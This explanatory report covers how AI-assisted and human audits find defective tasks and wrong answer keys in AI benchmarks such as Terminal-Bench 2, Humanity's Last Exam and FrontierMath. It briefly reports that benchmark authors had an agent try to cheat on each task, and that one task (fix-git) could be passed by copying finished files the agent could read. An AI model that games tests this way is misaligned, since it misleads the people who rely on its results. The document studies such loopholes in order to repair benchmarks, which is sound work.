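In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) released ScienceAgentBench-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark that changes exactly the 12 tasks with confirmed defects. They say they started from BenchGuard's findings, checked them and fixed the defects. Their work confirms that the defects were worth repairing, but it doesn't include an independent search for others.

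The 12 defects are much better evidence about the limits of human review. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a thorough process. Graduate students spent at least 2.5 to 3 hours on average adapting the program for each task. Nine subject experts then validated the tasks, which led to 41 revised instructions and three removed tasks. In a final round, the students checked tasks written by others and ran the programs to reproduce the results. They refined another 29 tasks and removed one. At least 12 of the remaining 102 tasks, or 12%, were still defective.

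The procedure may explain some of these misses. Chen and colleagues report that the experts saw the instruction, a description of the data, the reference program and a grading rubric, but don't list the evaluation script. Without it, an expert couldn't have noticed that the script for task 12 expects drug names. Running the reference program wouldn't have revealed the fault either if the program and the script use the same format. A human reviewer with all the files and BenchGuard's checklist might have caught it, but nobody has tested this.

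Repairing the 12 tasks raised scores only slightly. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved one more task, rising from 44.1% to 45.1%, and Codex with GPT-5.2 solved two more, rising from 43.1% to 45.1%. Some of the repaired tasks are probably still too hard for these agents, and others may have had faults that the agents could already work around.

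## 168 benchmarks, and tests on defects that authors later fixed

BenchGuard's results come from two scientific benchmarks. Wang and colleagues built a more general auditor, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major defects in 25.7% of the tasks. People have checked only about a hundred of its findings, so the reliability of that figure depends on how well those checks represent the rest.

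### An agent that opens the files itself

Tu and colleagues gave the model all of a task's files in one prompt. ABA uses two agents. Given a benchmark's name and web address, the first agent downloads the code and data, works out what counts as one task, and writes a program that lists where each task's instruction, reference answer and grading code are. It also leaves notes on how the grading works.

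The second agent audits one task per session. In the main audit, it was Claude Code running Opus 4.7, with access to a command line and file search. It can find and open the data file that a grading script reads, even if nobody included that file in a prompt.

The agent has to judge whether most of five competent developers, seeing only the task's instruction, would write solutions that the tests reject. If so, the task is defective. A defect is major if no amount of expertise could make up for it, and minor if a developer could work out the expected solution with some effort, for example by reading the project's history. A task that is clear but very hard counts as sound. Each finding has to cite the relevant files and suggest a repair.

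Wang and colleagues selected benchmarks reported in at least two of five recent model releases, and added benchmarks from papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They excluded benchmarks with subjective grading. They audited a sample of each large benchmark, usually 200 or 500 tasks.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major finding |
|---|---|---|---|
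| Safety | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tools | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% |

Another 15.1% of tasks had only minor findings. Mathematics has the lowest rate, probably because most answers are a single number that a simple program can check. Most major findings in mathematics concern unclear questions. In safety, about half concern the grading, which often relies on a language model or a list of criteria.

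The rates vary even more within a domain. In mathematics, ABA reported no major defects in 60 problems from the AIME competition, but it reported them in 118 of 200 questions from NaturalReasoning. It reported major defects in nearly every task of three benchmarks: 195 of 200 in ClinBench, 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. The likely cause of such high rates is either a defect in something the tasks share, such as a grading script, or a mistake that the auditor repeated. A reviewer could probably confirm or dismiss hundreds of these findings by checking a few.

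### Correcting the 25.7%

Reviewers checked 56 major findings from the files-only audit. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. The reviewers started from ABA's argument for each defect, which may have made them more likely to agree.

If 73% of the flagged tasks are defective, the share of tasks with a major defect falls to

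$$0.73\times 25.7\%=18.8\%,$$

or about 6,400 tasks instead of 8,819. The lenient precision gives 23.4%. With only 56 findings, the strict precision has a 95% interval of about 60% to 83%, which would put the corrected share between 15.5% and 21.3%.

This correction isn't justified for all 168 benchmarks, because the 56 findings come from 12 widely reported ones, such as SWE-bench Verified and the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified. None of the 12 is from the safety or medical domains, which have the highest rates. Wang and colleagues give separate counts for 11 of the 12, in which ABA flagged 442 of 3,151 tasks (14%). Those 442 tasks are only 5% of all the flagged tasks, fewer than ClinBench, BenchmarkCards and PrefCleanBench have together.

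ABA's precision would be higher on the other benchmarks if they really contain more defects, but lower if it flags more of their tasks because it misinterprets them. Checking a random sample of flagged tasks from each domain would help to settle this.

The 73% also applies to findings rather than tasks. ABA reported 14,024 major issues in 8,819 tasks, an average of 1.6 per task. A task is defective if any of its findings is right, so 18.8% is too low even if the 73% holds everywhere.

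The correction also ignores defects that ABA missed. The full relation is

$$\text{defect rate}=\frac{\text{flagged share}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}},$$

so with 73% precision and 50% recall, the defect rate would be 37.5%. Nobody has measured recall across the 168 benchmarks, but human audits of three of them limit how high it can be.

| Benchmark | Major findings | Major or minor findings | Defective tasks according to people |
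|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 21 | 57 | 82 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks) | 85 | 227 | 249 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (89 tasks) | 5 | 24 | 28 |

The first two columns of counts give the number of tasks ABA flagged from the files alone. The last column gives the verdicts of OpenAI's engineers for the first two benchmarks and the maintainers' repairs for the third. Even if every major finding were correct, ABA's major findings would cover at most 26% of the defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 34% in SWE-Bench Pro and 18% in Terminal-Bench 2. ABA's strict definition of "major" explains some of this gap, but even its major and minor findings together must have missed at least 25 of the 82 defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

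So 25.7% is the share of audited tasks that one model flagged under one standard. The true defect rate could be lower or higher.

### Sixty cents per task

Wang and colleagues estimated the cost from ten audits on each of six benchmarks. The average ranged from $0.40 per task for MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images, to $0.80 for OSWorld-Verified. Across the six, it was about $0.60, so auditing all 34,285 tasks would have cost around $20,000. Each audit uses between 100,000 and 600,000 input tokens, but the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for most of them because they are repeated from earlier steps.

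The cost per useful finding depends on the benchmark. Auditing SWE-bench Verified cost about $210 and turned up 21 tasks with major findings, or $10 each. At the overall rate of 25.7%, each would cost about $2.30. These figures leave out the first agent's work and the time people spend on triage.

BenchGuard with Opus 4.6 cost 12 cents per task on BIXBench. Wang and colleagues ran ABA with the same model on the same tasks and scored it with BenchGuard's own program.

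| | ABA | BenchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BIXBench, exact recall | 15 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| BIXBench, partial or better | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| BIXBench, exact precision on revised tasks | 50.0% | 38.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench, exact recall | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| ScienceAgentBench, partial or better | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

ABA had two more matches on BIXBench, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because BenchGuard's count with Opus changed by five when Tu and colleagues added summaries of agents' attempts. For a small benchmark with tidy files, the single prompt seems the better value. ABA's advantage is that it can audit a benchmark with an unfamiliar layout without anyone preparing the files.

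### What recorded runs add

ABA can also read recordings of agents attempting a task, along with the test results. Wang and colleagues compared audits with and without recordings on eight benchmarks. With recordings, the share of tasks with a major finding rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and the share with only minor findings fell by 2.4.

On average, the files-only audit also reported 53% of the major issues that ABA found with recordings. Wang and colleagues take this overlap as support for the files-only audit, but an auditor without recordings would miss nearly half of those issues. ABA found changes in the environment since release only with recordings, whereas it found ambiguous metadata and leaked tests mainly from the files. A team that already has recordings would therefore benefit from running both modes.

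With recordings, reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified (92%) and at least partly agreed with 24 (96%). This precision is higher than the 73% for files alone, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 73% covers 12 benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified may be easier to audit.

An auditor that can see which tasks an agent failed might just flag those. Wang and colleagues checked for this by counting the flagged tasks that the agent had passed. On most of the eight benchmarks, the auditor flagged about as many of these tasks with recordings as without, or more. So the extra findings don't only restate the score.

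The drawback is having to run the agents if no recordings exist yet. In the first audit for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of the coding benchmark, a model compared each task's instruction, tests and reference solution without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. The second audit required four combinations of agent and model to attempt every task, which would be 2,924 runs for the 731 public tasks. A model then judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure.

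Some faults are easier to find by running code than by reading recordings. Buchanan and colleagues found that inexpensive models agreed poorly on which Terminal-Bench tasks had stopped working since release, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41. Rerunning the reference solution is a simpler test, because a solution that used to pass will fail if the task has broken.

Running a deliberately wrong solution can likewise expose a lenient grader. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the graders for six of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark, accepted a corrupted output. In 33 of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted a result that was nearly right. This evidence needs little interpretation, but auditors can get it only if they can turn a suspicion into a solution to run.

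### Terminal-Bench 2: three hours of review per task

Later repairs to a benchmark can serve as a reference set, and Terminal-Bench 2 is a demanding test because its authors had already checked it carefully. Human review took an average of three hours per task, or about 267 hours for all 89. The authors also had an AI agent try to cheat on each task. Within months, the maintainers were preparing repairs, and version 2.1 changed 28 tasks. Eight of these had stopped working only because of outside changes, such as new package versions. The other 20 had faults in their instructions, tests or resource limits, and most of these faults probably existed at release.

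Wang and colleagues tested ABA against an earlier draft of the repairs, covering 22 tasks. They excluded four tasks whose repairs only changed resource limits or the reference solution, and divided the rest into 21 issues. Using Opus 4.6 and recorded runs, ABA identified the root cause of 14 issues (67%) and at least partly matched 17 (81%).

| Where the defect is | Issues | Root cause found | Partial match | Missed |
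|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Tests or grading | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Environment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

ABA was much better at finding unclear instructions than at finding faulty tests. The numbers are small, but Tu and colleagues' models were also good at detecting missing information.

The 67% recall depends on how Wang and colleagues drew up the list. They note that the repairs did not address one of the 21 issues, a test that downloads data from the internet. Without it, recall is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Recall would fall more, to 14 out of 25, or 56%, if the list included one fault for each of the four excluded tasks, because ABA missed all of their faults. One of these tasks could run out of memory on some machines, which a user of the benchmark would surely call a defect.

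The repairs are also not fully independent of ABA's method. The maintainers hadn't seen ABA's findings, but they used Buchanan and colleagues' AI audit workflow, which newly identified 14 of the 28 tasks in the final release. Buchanan and colleagues tested that workflow with Opus 4.6, the model that ABA used here. Defects that such models find easily are therefore probably overrepresented on the list, which would make ABA's recall look too high.

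The list of repairs is also incomplete, which makes precision look too low. Only 14 of ABA's 24 findings (58%) matched a repair. But ABA flagged 11 other tasks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on seven of those tasks by hand and fully agreed with eight of the findings. One of the eight concerned a task with a speed limit measured in microseconds.

In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Jonathan Gabor describes a much simpler audit of the same benchmark. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It rated 15 tasks at 3 or below. Gabor judged ten of these to be real problems and two to be false alarms, and he lacked the expertise to assess the other three. Precision was therefore between 67% and 87%, depending on how many of those three were real problems.

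The lowest rating went to fix-git, where the agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them. The tests checked only the files' contents, and finished copies were in a folder the agent could read, so it could pass by copying them. The maintainers later fixed this defect, but ABA had missed it despite using a newer model and recorded runs, possibly because Gabor asked specifically about test coverage, whereas ABA's central question is whether a competent developer would unfairly fail.

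Gabor's audit also found that the reference solution for regex-log breaks the task's instructions by accepting certain badly formed internet addresses, and no test checks for them. Version 2.1 doesn't change this task.

Buchanan and colleagues also tested their workflow on 34 random tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. This time, people also reviewed the tasks that the workflow didn't flag. It flagged 14 tasks, and reviewers confirmed 12 (86%). The reviewers also found three defects it had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader whose verdict varied from run to run, and a question with two plausible answers. If these were in three unflagged tasks, recall was at most 12 out of 15, or 80%. The workflow also missed two bugs in shared grading code, although it had flagged some of the affected tasks for other reasons.

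### Repairing tasks or deleting them

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing every task with a finding raised the top score from 82.2% to 90.8%, and some of the leading submissions moved by seven places. Buchanan and colleagues instead ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, and no agent moved by more than three places.

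The two results come from different agents, and deletion is also the weaker test, because removing hard tasks raises scores whether or not the tasks are defective. Repairing a task can raise or lower scores. In polyglot-c-py, the task's test had rejected any solution that left an extra file in a folder, which the instruction didn't forbid. After the maintainers changed the test, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. In overfull-hbox, a broken setup had let wrong outputs pass, and the repair lowered the pass rate from 53% to 37%.

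### Flagging the right task for the wrong reason

A maintainer can only make such repairs if the auditor identifies the actual defect. In Gabor's audit, Claude failed to do this for extract-moves-from-video, a task that asks an agent to transcribe moves from a video. Claude flagged the tests for requiring only 90% accuracy, but that threshold is in the instruction, so Gabor counted the flag as a false alarm. The actual defect was that the task relied on a YouTube link that might stop working. The maintainers later put the video in the task's own files.

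Claude's flag therefore counts as a hit when scored by task, but not when scored by root cause. A maintainer who trusted Claude's finding would have raised the threshold and left the unreliable link in place. ABA identified the link as the problem.

Recall can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by task or by root cause. Suppose a benchmark has 20 defective tasks, and an auditor flags 18 of them but names the right defect in only eight. Recall is 90% by task and 40% by root cause. An auditor that flagged every task with a vague complaint would reach 100% by task and 0% by root cause.

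*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, measures this difference. Its test set, Task Verification Bench, consists of defects that benchmark authors acknowledged when they released new versions. The auditor receives only the original files. GPT-5.4 with the coding agent Codex identified the right defect in 35–60% of cases across SWE-bench and two parts of Terminal-Bench. Counting every flagged task as a success overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points.

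ABA's 67% on Terminal-Bench 2 is a little higher, but ABA had access to recorded runs, and Wang and colleagues had left out four tasks with the kinds of fault ABA tends to miss. The workshop paper likewise reports that models are more useful for defects in a task's text than for faults in its infrastructure, which still require human expertise. Models newer than GPT-5.4 would probably do better on both.

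The paper also reports that GPT-5.4 became a worse auditor when it could run the benchmark's grading system, because it tended to attribute failures to its own code rather than to the benchmark. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. ABA did better with recorded runs, but those were other agents' attempts, so it had no solution of its own that could be at fault. A team whose auditor can run the tests could have one model attempt the task and another judge why the attempt failed.

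## Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath: questions few people can check

A reviewer of a coding task can often check a suspected error by opening a file or running a test. Checking a research-level question in mathematics or biology may take hours, and few people know the subject well enough to try. Expert review is therefore weakest on the hardest questions, which developers rely on to compare the best models.

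### How Humanity's Last Exam admitted its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from more than 100 subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) on behalf of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

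Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to show that leading models got their questions wrong. Scale AI reports that 13,000 questions then went to human expert review and that the first public release had 3,000. In the first round, reviewers rated whether a question suited its subject and was complex enough. The best questions were selected in a second round. Reviewers didn't have to verify the rationale (the contributor's explanation of the answer) in full if this would take more than five minutes. After the release, a bug bounty collected reports of remaining errors.

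The five-minute limit is understandable. Reading 13,000 questions once takes about 1,080 hours at five minutes each, but 26,000 hours at two hours each, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. The reviewers also have to come from more than 100 subjects.

But the model filter made careful review more necessary, because a question with a wrong key is very likely to pass it. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. If models match the key on 70% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes those and leaves 285. Models rarely give the same wrong answer as a faulty key, so perhaps 48 of the 50 faulty questions also remain. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 14% (48 of 333) before review begins.

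The filter also favors trick questions. One HLE question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. Only five atoms of this element have ever been made, it is probably a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Scale Labs describes a separate clean-up that used models with web search to help find questions whose answers were too easy to look up. This doesn't help much with finding wrong answer keys, because when the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer appears to have failed.

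### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, noticed errors while testing its own agent on HLE's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It then worked with experts in both subjects to check the answers and rationales against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as human review combined with AI-backed analysis. FutureHouse reported that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature.

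FutureHouse calls this a 95% interval, but it looks too narrow. With simple random sampling, a margin of 3.7 points requires about 580 questions, nearly a quarter of HLE. Fewer are needed if the sample covers most of the questions in the two subjects. For a sample of 150, 3.7 points would be one standard error, and the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 36%.

When an answer key conflicts with the literature, the key may be wrong, or specialists may simply be unable to confirm it. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. HLE's key is one hour, but FutureHouse read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an ampule immediately. This key is probably wrong. Another key says that adult snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, have been recorded feeding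 on nectar. FutureHouse found no such record but accepted that one might exist, so the fault is that a specialist can't confirm the answer.

The ampule question also shows how an AI research tool can fail as an auditor. FutureHouse traced the likely mistake to a slide from a pharmacy regulator's meeting, and the slide also misleads research tools. A tool that finds it will confirm the wrong answer key and cite the slide as its source.

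HLE's makers responded by revising their paper and reviewing a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. They found an expert disagreement rate of about 18% and argued that this is normal for difficult material, such as complex health topics, on which physicians often disagree. The rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

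Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for combining verdicts, as in the SWE-bench reviews. The two audits also covered different questions. Both figures only approximate the share of wrong answer keys, but even 18% is large enough to matter when leading models are a few points apart.

### HLE-Verified

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions and checks the problem, answer and rationale of each one separately.

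In the first stage, outside specialists judged the three parts. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they had positive reasons to think its problem and answer were sound. They accepted 668 questions unchanged.

The second stage covered questions that looked fixable without changing what they test. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and internal experts chose from or combined these proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain, with a note on the kind of specialist who could resolve each one.

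The 1,143 revisions are 46% of HLE, but many of them changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. The share that matters for scoring can be estimated from the results. On the text-only questions with a revised problem or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.04 percentage points. On all text-only questions, it rose by 9.95. If the score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up

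$$\frac{9.95}{38.04}=26\%$$

of the total. Four other models give the same figure to the nearest point, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. Even the 26% includes some questions with correct keys. In computer science, for instance, 95% of the defects in problem statements were errors of notation or terminology.

Whether a question was labelled uncertain depended on the reviewers' expertise as well as the question's quality. Most reviewers had a master's degree or a doctorate, but a degree in chemistry doesn't qualify someone to check every specialty within it. Zhai and colleagues restricted repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could reproduce the answers. In engineering and the humanities, roughly three quarters of the questions that failed the first stage had uncertain problem statements. Almost none of these questions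 had a rationale that reviewers could call definitely wrong, but these subjects may still contain many errors.

Some corrections are open to dispute. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the hardware performs the two calculations differently, which produces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, and the revised question is easier for a model that has learned only the formula.

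### Why the repaired questions look easy

The table compares scores before and after the revision. The last column is calculated from the others, using the 26% estimate.

| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
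| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

The models' ranking hardly changes, but every model does at least as well on the repaired questions as on the others. The difference is greatest for the weaker models, such as Grok, which scores 43% on the repaired questions and 24% on the rest.

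HLE's original filter may explain this. An easy question could enter the benchmark if its key was wrong, because the models' correct answers counted as failures. Correcting the key makes the question easy again. Some of the other questions are also in the uncertain group and may still have wrong keys, which would lower the scores in the last column.

A less welcome explanation is that models helped to repair the questions, so some of the new answer keys may be models' answers. The scores alone can't rule this out, but Grok misses 57% of the repaired questions, so most of the new keys can't be answers that all seven models reliably give.

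Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. All seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, and Qwen3-Max gained 8.2, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

A team can also avoid repairs by keeping only the questions it trusts. FutureHouse released a subset of HLE's chemistry and biology questions that both people and AI tools had validated. Scores on such a subset aren't comparable with scores on all of HLE. Interpreting them also depends on knowing how the team chose the questions, because requiring models to confirm the answer key tends to remove sound questions that models can't yet solve.

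### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours and the hardest take days. A program marks the answers, which are usually numbers or formulas, so nobody normally reads a model's argument.

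Few mathematicians can check many of these problems by solving them. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the most informative human baseline at 30–50%, based on a competition in which teams attempted a small part of the benchmark. Specialists in the relevant subjects were underrepresented, but a benchmark that covers most of modern mathematics would need many of them.

Some errors surfaced before the full audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. The first fixed the grader, so Epoch could regrade the models' saved answers. The second fixed a problem statement, so models had to be run again on the corrected problem. To limit this work, Epoch reran only models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

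In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and said it would complete a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. It published the second version on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
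| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems remaining | 295 | 43 |

Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, leaving 338. The error rate was slightly lower in Tier 4 than in the lower tiers, but the errors there were much harder to fix. Epoch removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only five of the 128 in the lower tiers. Repairing a research-level problem may require new research, and deleting it takes less work.

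The flags in May covered about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and the final count was 147. Even if every flag was correct, they caught at most about 80% of the errors that Epoch eventually addressed. The rest may have come from the human reviewers or from further model runs.

Epoch doesn't report what the audit cost. If an expert needs five hours to derive each answer, checking all 350 problems takes 1,750 hours, while checking only the flagged third takes about 580. Checking takes even less time if the model identifies the faulty step, because an expert can often judge a specific objection to a proof much faster than they can find the error unaided. But an expert who follows the model's argument instead of working independently is more likely to accept a plausible mistake.

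Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". A wrong sign or a missing condition can make the final answer wrong even if the rest of the author's work is sound. Model rankings were similar after the corrections, but all scores were higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Such scores were probably out of reach before the audit. If no model could match the answer key on a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version. Readers could have taken the 50% to mean that the model was far from the maximum score, when it may have been close.

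With scores this high, a few remaining errors would matter. Two of the 43 Tier 4 problems are public, and each of the 41 private ones is worth 2.4 percentage points. A score of 88% on the private problems means about five failures, and those are the obvious place to look for more errors in the answer key.

### When models correct the tests that rank them

These audits are partly circular. If a model flags a question's official answer as wrong and reviewers accept the model's answer instead, its score rises on the benchmark that developers use to judge it.

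Suppose models dispute 100 of 350 answer keys, and the key is wrong in 80 cases and the models in 20. Reviewers accept all 80 valid objections, but they also accept five invalid ones because the arguments are convincing. Of their 85 changes, 94% are improvements, and the other five replace a correct key with a model's mistake. Every model that shares those five mistakes gains 1.4 percentage points, and a model that solves the five problems correctly loses 1.4 points.

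Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a valid objection. The model then loses a mark, but the benchmark is no worse than before the audit.

If a model makes the same error as the question's author, its answer matches the key, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. To find such errors, reviewers also need to check a random sample of undisputed questions, as in the factual-consistency study.

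Stable rankings are only weak evidence that the new answer keys are correct. If the keys had been copied from one model's answers, that model would probably have risen in the ranking, so Epoch's result is evidence against this. But if the leading models make the same mistake, as they occasionally do on MMLU, a key that includes it raises all their scores and may leave their order unchanged.

Adding more models has the same weakness. Zhai and colleagues treat agreement between models as a reason to investigate, not as proof. But their repair prompt shows a model the original answer, the rationale and earlier models' responses, so if several models support the same correction, they may be repeating material from the prompt. The main safeguard is the experts' final decision, which depends on how well they can check the answer themselves.

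OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions, while Epoch holds back the rest. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the held-out ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Comparing the two scores can reveal whether a model has memorised solutions, but the held-out answers can contain errors too.

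### Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion

A question's author can often confirm an error quickly. If the author rereads a proof and finds a wrong sign, that admission is stronger evidence than a defence of the answer key would be, because the author knows what the question was meant to ask and is conceding their own mistake. A defence may rest on the same misunderstanding that produced the question.

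Independent derivation is stronger. Someone works out the answer without seeing the key or any model's response, preferably by a different method. One repaired HLE question asks for the dimension of a space that algebraic geometers write as $H^0(\mathbb{P}^n,\Omega^1(2))$. The original formula was wrong, and the correction can be checked with simple counting. The space consists of lists of $n+1$ linear expressions in the variables $x_0,\dots,x_n$ such that multiplying each expression by its own variable and adding the results gives zero. The expressions have $(n+1)^2$ coefficients between them. There is one independent condition for each of the $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ possible products of two variables, so the dimension is

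$$(n+1)^2-\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A reader who follows this argument doesn't need to trust the model or the expert who proposed the correction. The reader can also calculate cases with small $n$, which Zhai and colleagues report exposed the error in the original formula. A short program can run such a check for many problems with numerical answers.

Formal proof goes further, because a program checks every step of a Lean proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the program can't check whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. A person who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to compare the two, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof. Epoch AI uses Lean for a newer benchmark of 68 mathematical problems. Another project had already translated 50 of them into Lean, and Epoch had AI translate the other 18. Epoch notes that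 its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors.

FrontierMath problems require an answer rather than a proof, so an auditor using Lean would have to formalise each problem and prove that the answer key is correct. For many problems, this could take longer than the original review.

For questions that formal proof can't settle, such as what snakeflies eat, the closest equivalent to a proof is the primary source. This may be an observation, an experiment or the text of a pharmacy standard. A model can save the expert hours by finding the source, but the expert has to open it and check that it supports the answer.

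## Calculating when a cheaper audit is good enough

Expert time limited the audits of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath and is the largest expense in most other audits. The amount of expert time a team can safely save depends on how much missed defects and false alarms would harm the people who use the benchmark.

This example reuses the invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 60 of them defective, in which an automated check flags 48 of the defective items and 94 sound ones. Suppose expert review costs $10 per item (eight minutes at $75 per hour) and model inspection costs $0.30 per item, about what Tu and colleagues paid per task to run five models.

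### The price of the last twelve defects

| Audit | Cost | Defects found | Cost per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review all items | $10,000 | 60 | $167 |
| Model inspects all items, experts review the 142 flags | $1,720 | 48 | $36 |
| Difference | $8,280 | 12 | $690 |

The average of $167 makes full review look like a better deal than it is, because the last 12 defects cost $690 each. In general, let $c_e$ and $c_m$ be the prices of an expert review and a model inspection, $d$ the defect rate, $r$ the check's recall and $f$ the share of sound items it wrongly flags. The check then flags a share $p=dr+(1-d)f$ of all items, and each extra defect that full review finds costs

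$$\frac{(1-p)\,c_e-c_m}{d\,(1-r)}=\frac{0.858\times 10-0.30}{0.06\times 0.2}=\$690.$$

The break-even point is $690 of harm per missed defect. Below that, the cheaper audit is the better choice. If 30% of the items were defective, finding each extra defect would cost only $110, so full review makes more sense for benchmarks with many defects. The harm also depends on who reuses the data. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks that had copied the questions, so a defect in a popular source dataset can do harm in several places.

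These calculations assume that experts never miss a defect. If they notice only 90%, full review finds 54 defects and the cheaper audit about 43, so each extra defect found by full review costs $767. But experts may miss fewer defects when they read the model's explanations. If the explanations help them confirm all 48 flagged defects, full review finds only six more, at $1,380 each.

Without that help, about five defects remain among the 99 flagged items that the first expert cleared. A second expert could find about four of them for $990, or roughly $230 each, if the two experts don't tend to miss the same defects. Having one expert review the 858 unflagged items would cost $794 per defect found, so the second opinion is the better use of money.

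A team rarely knows $d$, $r$ and $f$ in advance, but it can audit in stages. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) first used a model to check the existing labels of 1,047 medical calculation problems, in order to decide whether it was worth recalculating the labels, which is more expensive.

### Checking the items nobody flagged

A real auditor doesn't know that 12 defects are missing. To estimate the number, experts can review a random sample of the unflagged items. If they find $k$ defects in $n$ of the 858, the estimated number missed is $858\,k/n$, and

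$$\text{estimated recall}=\frac{48}{48+858\,k/n}.$$

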